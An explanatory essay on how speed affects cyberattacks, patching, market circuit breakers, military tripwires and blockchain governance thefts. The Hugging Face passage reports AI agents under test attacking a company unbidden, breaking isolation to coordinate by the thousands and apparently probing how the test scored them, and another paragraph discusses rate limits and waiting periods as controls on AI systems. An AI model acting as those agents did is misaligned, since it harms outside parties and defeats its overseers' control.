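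Suppose attackers never get faster. They exploit a third of flaws on the day of publication, a third after 100 days and a third after 1,000. A researcher who checks many years later will see all of these attacks and calculate a median delay of 100 days, but one who checks 90 days after publication will see only the first third and calculate a median of zero.

Attacks in the early years may also look slower than they were. Jericho (2026), in *Zero Day Clock*, points out that almost nobody systematically recorded exploited flaws in 2018. Researchers added many later, so the recorded date of an old attack might be well after it began. He also found that the website defined its measure in two ways, as the days until a confirmed attack and as the days until a working exploit became available, which can happen long before anyone uses it.

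Jericho works on VulnDB, a commercial database, so he has a reason to criticise a free alternative. But the two sources' counts differ widely. For 2024, Zero Day Clock listed 320 flaws that attackers had used by the day of publication, while VulnDB listed 89.

Other organisations have measured the same race in different ways:

| Source | What it measures | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
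| Zero Day Clock | Median time to exploitation, by CVE year | 771 days (2018) | 0 days (2025) |
| VulnCheck | Median time to exploitation, by when the exploitation became known | 120 days (2025) | 80 days (first half of 2026) |
| Rapid7 | Median time until the flaw joins a US government list of exploited flaws | 8.5 days | 5.0 days |
| Mandiant | Average time to exploitation | 63 days (2018) | Less than zero |

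VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) is an especially useful check on Zero Day Clock, which uses VulnCheck's data. VulnCheck counted 495 flaws, of any age, with exploitation newly reported in the first half of 2026. Attackers took more than a month to exploit 61% of them and more than a year to exploit 30%. The share exploited by the day of publication fell from 28.9% in 2025 to 23.4%, the opposite of Zero Day Clock's trend.

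VulnCheck's method has the opposite weakness, because old flaws that come to light late raise its median. Even so, that median fell by a third in about six months. Rapid7 (2026) also reports a fall, although it only looks at flaws on the government's list. Attackers are probably getting faster, but the fall from 771 days to zero greatly exaggerates the change. VulnCheck and Rapid7 both sell security services, so they have little reason to play down the threat.

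The Zero Day Clock figures have already influenced policy arguments. The Cipher Brief piece repeats the website's forecast of a one-minute average by 2028 and concludes that human review may ensure defeat in some cyber conflicts. Extrapolating the trend to 2028 is risky because the counting method produces part of it.

Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports an average below zero for Mandiant's data, which means that attackers often used flaws before anyone published them. This average can also be misleading. The attackers knew something the defenders didn't, but they didn't necessarily think faster. However quickly a defender reacts, it can't install a patch for a flaw that the software's maker hasn't heard of.

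### How quickly defenders repair one

Organisations take much longer to install patches than the machines in DARPA's 2025 contest took to write them. Tenable's *Vulnerability Watch* (2026) cites Verizon figures showing that the median time to patch was 32 days and has since increased. Thirty-two days is about 1,000 times as long as the 45 minutes in DARPA's contest. An American health official quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* put the average at 491 days in health care, compared with 60 to 90 days elsewhere.

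These figures mostly measure how long organisations take to install patches that software makers have already written. Gerlach (2026), in *Time to Exploit Went Negative. Your Code Was Never On the Clock*, lists some of the reasons for the delay, such as arguing about how serious a flaw is and waiting for the next maintenance window. A hospital may also have to test the patch on a scanner that doctors need all day. The Cyber Grand Challenge represented this problem by taking a program offline for one round, or less than six minutes, when it was patched.

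For a published flaw, an organisation is exposed for roughly:

*exposure = time to repair − time to exploit*

If an organisation takes 32 days to install a patch and attackers take five days to exploit the flaw, the organisation is exposed for 27 days. If attackers become 120 times faster and take one hour, the exposure grows by only 18%, to almost 32 days. If the organisation installed the patch in one day, it would not be exposed to the five-day attackers and would be exposed to the one-hour attackers for 23 hours.

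When defenders are slow, attackers gain little from extra speed, while defenders would gain much more by shortening their delays. Extra speed matters more to attackers once defenders are also fast.

The formula treats each flaw separately, but attackers can also exploit more flaws at once. Rapid7 counted 146 exploited flaws among the more serious ones in 2025, up from 71 in 2024. If the same maintenance team has to install twice as many urgent patches, some will probably wait longer. An attacker with cheap machines could take advantage of the delay without exploiting any single flaw faster.

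### How quickly anyone notices

Detection adds another delay. In Mandiant's investigations of intrusions in 2024, the median time between a break-in and its discovery was 11 days. By contrast, Help Net Security reports that one criminal group could break in and pass its access to another in 22 seconds. Such a quick transfer probably depends on the groups arranging it beforehand.

According to Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), criminals try to be fast, while espionage groups try to remain undetected for as long as possible. A spy who reads an organisation's email for a year may learn more than one who copies it all in a minute and sets off an alarm. The patient spy benefits much more from the defenders' slow detection than from a fast attack.

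In July 2026 a group of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website lets developers share AI models. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing their hacking ability, and nobody had told them to attack the company. The dates come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and from press reports:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | The agents attack Hugging Face |
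| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish reports |

The agents had finished their attack before OpenAI's staff knew there was anything to stop. A week after it ended, OpenAI learned that its agents were probably responsible. Hugging Face may have noticed the break-in before disclosing it, so the table doesn't show exactly how quickly Hugging Face's staff reacted.

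METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that about 1,200 of the agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents had joined the attack. A person would need eight days without sleep to spend ten seconds on each message or file. The staff's difficulty probably came as much from the number of agents as from how fast each one worked. METR thought the agents' main aim was to learn how the test would score them.

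### Where the speed argument is strongest

Of the conflicts that could do widespread harm, cyber conflict is where a much faster adversary is most plausible. An attacker can cross a network in milliseconds and expand by copying its software instead of building factories.

Even in cyberspace, the evidence doesn't show a fast but unskilled machine beating skilled people. Mayhem finished last in 2016, and the systems that did much better in 2025 had gained new abilities as well as time. The danger comes from combining skill with speed and large numbers, which attackers can increasingly do. If several hundred agents can finish an attack before their owner notices, the other side may not be able to respond in time.

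The effects of an attack often take longer to unfold than the attack itself. When criminals lock an organisation's files, it has to decide whether to pay them or rebuild its systems, and either negotiating the payment or rebuilding may take weeks. A government that steals military plans still needs people or forces to use them. If it cuts off a city's electricity with a cyberattack, repair crews can drive to the substations and switch the power back on by hand, unless the attack has also destroyed equipment that takes months to replace.

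## Speed bumps, circuit breakers and tripwires

A bank that takes a day to check a suspicious payment can't keep up with a thief who empties an account in one second. But if the bank holds every large payment for two days, it can finish the check before the money leaves, whether the thief needed a second or an hour. This deliberate delay is a speed bump. A defender can also use a circuit breaker, which halts activity automatically when a measured quantity crosses a limit, or a tripwire, which commits the defender to a response in advance.

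Suppose a defender needs time *r* to notice an attack and stop it, an attacker needs time *a* to carry it out, and a delay *d* holds up only the attacker. The defender stops the attack if:

*r < a + d*

Faster thinking can shrink *a*, but not below zero, so a delay longer than *r* is enough against an opponent of any speed. If the delay also applies to the defender's response, *d* appears on both sides and cancels out.

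### Thirty-eight miles of fibre

The American stock exchange IEX put a 38-mile coil of optical fibre in front of its trading computers. The coil delays messages by 350 microseconds in each direction, according to National Law Review. Orders leave the coil in the sequence in which they entered it, so the faster firm's order still arrives first. The law firm Parker Poe (2016) therefore overstated the effect when it wrote that the delay leaves IEX members with faster technology no speed advantage over others.

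The coil mainly protects pegged orders, whose prices IEX's computer adjusts to follow the best prices on other exchanges. The computer receives those prices without the coil's delay. Suppose a share's price jumps elsewhere and a sniper's order reaches the coil 100 microseconds later. The coil delays the order by 350 microseconds, so it comes out 450 microseconds after the jump. If IEX's computer needs 250 microseconds to learn of the jump and change its prices, the order arrives too late, and would still be too late if the sniper had decided instantly. The SEC gave this protection as a reason for approving the delay in 2016, in a passage that Themis Trading quotes.

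Such a short delay works because the defender is a computer doing simple arithmetic. A person needs about a quarter of a second to react to a flash of light, roughly 700 times as long as the coil's delay. American rules also restrict longer delays. SEC staff treat delays of less than a millisecond as negligible, and FindKnowDo's *SEC Approves IEX's Registration as National Securities Exchange, Updates Automated Trading Interpretation* explains that a delay must be short enough not to impair fair access to an exchange's prices.

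Other exchanges have tried to slow only some orders. The Chicago Stock Exchange proposed a 350-microsecond delay for orders that would trade immediately against an existing offer, according to Markets Media's *Speed Bumps Questioned*. Market makers could still cancel their offers without delay. This would protect them from snipers, but it would also let them withdraw an offer when they saw an ordinary investor buying on another exchange.

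The best evidence on uneven delays comes from Canada, where the exchange TSX Alpha began delaying some orders by one to three milliseconds in 2015. *The Value of a Millisecond* (Chen, Foley and colleagues, 2017) found that fast traders used the delay to avoid unprofitable trades on Alpha, and that costs rose elsewhere in the market. Bank of Canada researchers found no evidence that the change harmed the market as a whole. The studies disagree about the size of the side effects, but an uneven delay clearly helps the traders who are exempt from it, and they may not be the slower or more deserving ones.

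### Trading in batches

Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed frequent batch auctions to eliminate the race for speed. The exchange collects orders for a short period, such as a tenth of a second, and then trades them all at one price, ignoring the sequence in which they arrived during that period.

The market maker's offer to sell at 1,001p went stale when the share's value rose to 1,003p. In a batch auction, the four snipers who want those shares have to outbid one another. Buying at any price below 1,003p is profitable, so their bids should push the price up to about 1,003p, and the market maker loses almost nothing.

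Being slightly faster still helps if news arrives just before a batch closes, when the fast trader can respond in time and the slow one can't. For news that arrives at a random moment:

*chance that the faster trader benefits = difference in reaction time ÷ length of batch*

With batches a tenth of a second long, a lead of 10 microseconds would matter once in 10,000 times. A person who needs ten seconds to react would need much longer batches. With hour-long batches, that person would miss the deadline for about one piece of news in 360.

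Trading in batches removes the reward for arriving first, but a faster mind could still use the time between batches to make better bids. In an hour, a mind a million times faster than a person would have 114 years of subjective time. Taiwan's stock exchange traded in batches for years, so the method is practical, but the exchange switched to continuous trading in 2020.

### Time locks and the Beanstalk theft

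Organisations run on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly, often delay decisions by days. Members vote with tokens that anyone can buy, and a program carries out any proposal that passes, even one that empties the treasury. *SoK: Attacks on DAOs* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual safeguards. After someone submits a proposal, the program waits before recording how many votes each member has. Voting typically lasts several days. A time lock may then delay the result, which gives members another chance to notice a theft.

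Beanstalk, which issued a cryptocurrency meant to be worth one dollar, also had an emergency route. According to Halborn's *Explained*, a proposal with two-thirds of the votes could skip the standard process and take effect after 24 hours. In April 2022 an attacker submitted proposals that seemed to donate money to Ukraine. *The Vulnerable Nature of Decentralized Governance in DeFi* (2023) explains that the proposals contained hidden code for taking Beanstalk's funds.

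The attacker waited out the 24 hours and then took a flash loan of about $1 billion. A borrower must take out and repay a flash loan in a single transaction, so the lender asks for no security. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025) reports that the attacker used the money to get about 80% of the votes, passed the proposal, took about $182 million, and repaid the loan, all in one transaction. The attacker's profit after costs was about $76 million. Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022) reports that the developers were alerted immediately and paused the system, but the money was already gone.

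Beanstalk's delay was therefore in the wrong place. Members had a day to read proposals that looked harmless, but no time to respond when the attacker's votes appeared. Veridise's *Flash loan governance vulnerability* points out that Beanstalk counted the votes people held at the moment of the count. If it had counted the votes they held even a few seconds earlier, the flash loan would have been useless, because a flash loan must be repaid within the same transaction. The attacker would have needed to buy the votes or borrow against collateral.

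The first organisation of this kind, called The DAO, shows what a longer delay can do. In June 2016 a thief took about $50 million from it through a flaw in its code. The DAO's rules prevented him from withdrawing the money for about a month. In that time most of the Ethereum community debated the theft and agreed to create a new version of the ledger in which it had not happened. They did this 33 days after a theft that had taken only hours. (A minority kept using the old version, where the theft still stands.)

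Delays also hold up the defenders. If prices crash, a lender may have to change its lending rules quickly to avoid losses. *Vault as a credit instrument* (2026) shows that a change can't help if the time lock lasts as long as the critical period in which the change would still protect anyone. With *w* for that period, a single delay has to satisfy:

*r < d < w*

If members need 24 hours to stop a bad proposal but have only six to prevent losses in a crash, no single delay works for both. One solution is to let a few trusted people pause the system or cancel a proposal immediately, while every other change waits out the delay. Feichtinger and colleagues warn that they could abuse this power to block legitimate decisions.

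### The five-second pause

A circuit breaker avoids most of the drawbacks of constant delay because it acts only when something looks wrong. Sandberg gives three requirements for its warning signal. The signal should be sufficient, appearing only when a halt is justified, to prevent false alarms. It should be necessary, appearing whenever a halt is justified, so that the breaker doesn't miss real dangers. It should also be of high quality, because a breaker may measure the wrong thing.

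The best-known test was the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. American share prices were already down that afternoon when they fell a further 5% or so in a few minutes, then recovered most of that almost as quickly. The fall began on CME, a Chicago exchange, in the E-Mini, a futures contract on the 500 largest American companies.

| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2.32 p.m. | A fund's program starts selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts |
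| 2.45:28 | The E-Mini's price drops sharply and CME pauses trading |
| 2.45:33 | Trading resumes, and the E-Mini soon starts to recover |
| About 2.47 | The Dow Jones index of leading shares reaches its low, about 9% below the previous day's close |
| 2.51 | The fund's program stops selling |
| About 3.00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices |

The program sold in proportion to recent trading volume, whatever the price. When fast traders began passing contracts back and forth, volume rose, so the program sold faster. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, investors who meant to reduce their holdings sold about 80,000 contracts between 2.32 and 2.45, while those who meant to increase theirs bought about 50,000. That left about 30,000 contracts with traders who mostly didn't want to keep them.

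Duffy (2010), CME's chairman, told the US Senate that the price then fell 12.75 points, or about 1.2%, in half a second. CME's system was monitoring for a chain reaction among stop orders, which are instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level. Each sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. When the system calculated that the waiting orders would move the price too far, it halted trading for five seconds.

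SEC slides (2010) date the start of the rebound to this pause. CME Group (2010) says the pause gave traders time to enter new orders. CME has an interest in praising its own system, and nobody knows what would have happened without the pause. But the fund's program kept selling for another five minutes while the price rose, which makes it less likely that the recovery began simply because the selling had stopped.

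Five seconds is too short for people to work out what has happened and agree on a response. The pause probably helped by interrupting the chain of sales and letting programs post new offers to buy. An advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

The pause also covered only the E-Mini. Individual shares kept falling after it ended, and some traded for a penny because the only offers left were ones nobody had expected to use. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares while other exchanges carried on. Euromoney's *FX comment* describes regulators' early hypothesis that this difference made the disruption worse. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at least 60% away from earlier prices, so some of the quickest buyers lost their bargains.

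### Choosing the trigger

The market-wide circuit breakers of 2010 required a fall of at least 10%, so the Flash Crash did not trigger them. In June that year the SEC added a five-minute halt for any share whose price had moved 10% within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). Since 2013, price limits have instead kept each share's price within a band around its recent average. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

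On 24 August 2015 these limits caused 1,278 halts in 471 shares and funds. Many funds trade on exchanges, as shares do, and their prices normally stay close to the value of the shares they own. That morning, traders couldn't calculate those values because some of the shares were not trading. One fund that tracked the 500 largest companies briefly fell about 26% when the companies themselves were down about 5%. Each halt followed its own rule, but together the halts left traders without the information they needed to bring prices back into line.

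China introduced market-wide circuit breakers on 4 January 2016. If an index of 300 large companies moved 5%, trading stopped for 15 minutes, and if it moved 7%, the market closed for the day. The market closed early on the first day and again on 7 January, when investors could trade for only about 15 minutes. Regulators suspended the circuit breakers that evening.

A common explanation is that investors rushed to sell before a trading halt trapped them. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues modeled this idea mathematically in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*. In their model, the prospect of a halt makes prices more likely to reach the limit. It's hard to prove that this happened in China, because frightened investors might have sold that week anyway.

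The two limits were also very close together. Suppose the market reopens after a 5% fall, and prices then move at random by about half a percentage point a minute. Even without a rush to sell, they have about a 32% chance of falling another two points within 16 minutes. If the second limit were six points away, as in the United States, the chance of reaching it would be about 0.3%. American market-wide breakers halted trading on four days in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, and trading resumed after 15 minutes each time.

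CME now uses a signal closer to what Sandberg considers high quality. Topstep's *CME Velocity Logic* explains that the system checks how far and how fast the price has moved, and whether enough new offers are arriving to support it. A large fall in an orderly market doesn't trigger it. But a breaker detects only what its designers thought to describe, and Sandberg warns that this can give people a false sense of security.

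### Troops who can't win

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the American economist Thomas Schelling asked what the few thousand Western soldiers in Berlin could do against a Soviet attack, and answered, "Bluntly, they can die." They couldn't have held the city, but an American government that had just lost thousands of soldiers would have found it very hard not to fight back, and Soviet leaders knew this. A faster attack would have captured Berlin sooner but still led to the war they wanted to avoid.

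An attacker who is certain of taking the city should still hold back if:

*p × C > G*

The threat deters an attack when *pC* > *G*, where *G* is what the city is worth to the attacker, *p* is the chance that the defender carries out the threat, and *C* is what the attacker would lose in the resulting war. If the attacker would lose ten times what the city is worth, the threat deters an attack when *p* is above 10%. The attacker's speed isn't in this condition, so thinking faster helps only if the attacker uses it to find a way to reduce *p* or *C*.

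Reducing *p* may be possible. Soldiers in Berlin made an American response more likely, but a president still had to order it. In Musgrave and Ward's survey experiments, reported in *The Tripwire Effect* (2023), the deaths of American troops in an imagined attack did little to increase public support for war. Reiter and Poast argue in *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021) that small forces often don't deter an attacker who expects to seize territory before help arrives, leaving others to decide whether to retake it.

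A fast Russian attack is a serious worry in the Baltic states. In wargames that RAND ran in 2014 and 2015, Russian forces took at most 60 hours to reach the outskirts of the Estonian and Latvian capitals. NATO stationed a battalion of roughly 1,000 troops in each Baltic state in 2017. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, NATO agreed to enlarge such forces where needed, which suggests that its members didn't want to rely on a tripwire alone.

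A fully automatic response would push *p* close to one, but then a false alarm could start the war. Nuclear powers can avoid much of this danger by ensuring that enough of their weapons would survive an attack. Britain keeps at least one submarine with nuclear missiles at sea at all times. Each new prime minister writes letters telling the submarine commanders what to do if an attack destroys the government. The response is decided in advance, but a commander doesn't need to open the letter within minutes and can first check whether the government still exists.

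Suppose a country has four submarines at sea and an attacker has a 50% chance of finding and destroying each one. If those chances are independent, at least one survives with probability:

*1 − 0.5⁴ ≈ 94%*

Leaders with a force of four submarines can wait for better information even if missiles take only five minutes to arrive. The weak point is the assumption that each submarine's chance of being found is independent of the others'. A very fast mind might use its time to discover a way of tracking submarines, and the same method would probably find all four.

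Indexed Finance, a blockchain organisation, used an automatic threat in 2023. Feichtinger and colleagues report that an attacker spent ten hours buying votes for a proposal that would let him take the organisation's remaining funds. A founder asked members to vote against it, and they narrowly defeated it. Fearing another attempt, members then proposed to lock the funds away where nobody could ever reach them.

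A second attacker arrived soon afterwards with too many votes for the members to defeat. But he had bought his votes after voting on the members' proposal began, so he couldn't block it, and it would take effect before his. He withdrew in return for about $10,000. The delays had given the members time to create the threat posed by their proposal, but the members were also lucky that the first attacker had bought too few votes.

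### Who controls the gate

The condition *r < a + d* assumes that the attacker can't remove the delay. In April 2026 attackers took about $285 million from Drift, a cryptocurrency exchange. Drift had no time lock on changes to its rules, so any two of the five people on its security council could change them immediately. The attackers tricked two of them into signing away control. According to BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026), the attackers then loosened Drift's withdrawal limits and circuit breakers and made 31 withdrawals in about 12 minutes.

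An exchange can delay anyone who trades there because it owns the computers, but a general can't make the enemy wait. White (2026), in *Untying the OODA Loop*, wants commanders to set up automatic circuit breakers before the fighting starts, but these can halt only the commanders' own machines. Two rival governments could each install one to prevent a flash war, though each would need some assurance that the other had done the same.

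A gate is also useless if the opponent can go round it. A bank may hold large transfers for two days, but the delay won't stop a thief who persuades the customer to hand over cash. An army may avoid the tripwire force and seize an undefended island. Closing every route is easiest where the defender designed the whole system, and hardest in a war, where an opponent may find a route the defender didn't know about.

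The delay must also be worth its cost. If the bank delays 10,000 payments and each delay costs the customer £2, the total cost is £20,000. If checking those payments stops five thefts of £10,000 each, the bank and its customers save £30,000 overall. Defenders can reduce the cost by delaying only actions that are rare and hard to undo, such as replacing the people who control an account.

These requirements also apply to safeguards for AI systems. An operator might limit how much a system can do in an hour or require a wait before any irreversible action. The system must not be able to change the limit, and someone has to use the wait to check what the system is doing.

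### An opponent who waits

Suppose a circuit breaker stops all withdrawals if more than $1 million leaves an organisation in an hour. A thief who knows this can take $900,000 an hour. If nobody notices for 11 days, the median time to discovery in Mandiant's 2024 investigations, the thief can take about $238 million. A second limit on withdrawals over a week would catch this, but the thief could stay below that limit too.

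Even so, the limits mean that a thief who could have taken everything in a second now needs days or weeks, and thinking a million times faster won't shorten the wait. Defenders have that long to notice a pattern, so the thief's success depends mostly on staying hidden.

That can be easy if nobody is watching the proposals. Synthetify, another blockchain organisation, gave its members seven days to vote on each one. According to Feichtinger and colleagues, an attacker spent two months submitting more than 20 meaningless proposals to see whether anyone would object. When nobody else voted, the attacker submitted one that took the organisation's money, and it passed unopposed. Across the 26 organisations Feichtinger and colleagues analysed, only about 5% of tokens took part in an average vote.

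People can also look at an attack without recognising it. In May 2023 members of Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from, approved a proposal that closely resembled one they had accepted before. The new one had a feature that let its author replace the code after the vote. A longer delay before the vote would have helped only if someone had used it to read the code more carefully.

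A delay may even help a fast opponent prepare. During a 24-hour wait, the opponent can use its far greater subjective time to plan its next step and work out how the defenders might respond. The defenders need to use the day well, for example by asking an independent expert to check the proposal.

Patient attackers are more vulnerable to expiry dates. Drift's attackers prepared for six months, according to BitPinas' *Drift Protocol Hack Explained*. BlockSec explains that signatures on this blockchain normally expire soon after signing, but the attackers used a feature that kept theirs valid indefinitely. When Drift changed the membership of its security council on 27 March, the signatures the attackers had collected became useless. By 30 March they had obtained new ones, and two days later they took the money. More frequent changes would have forced them to fool the council repeatedly, risking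 discovery each time.
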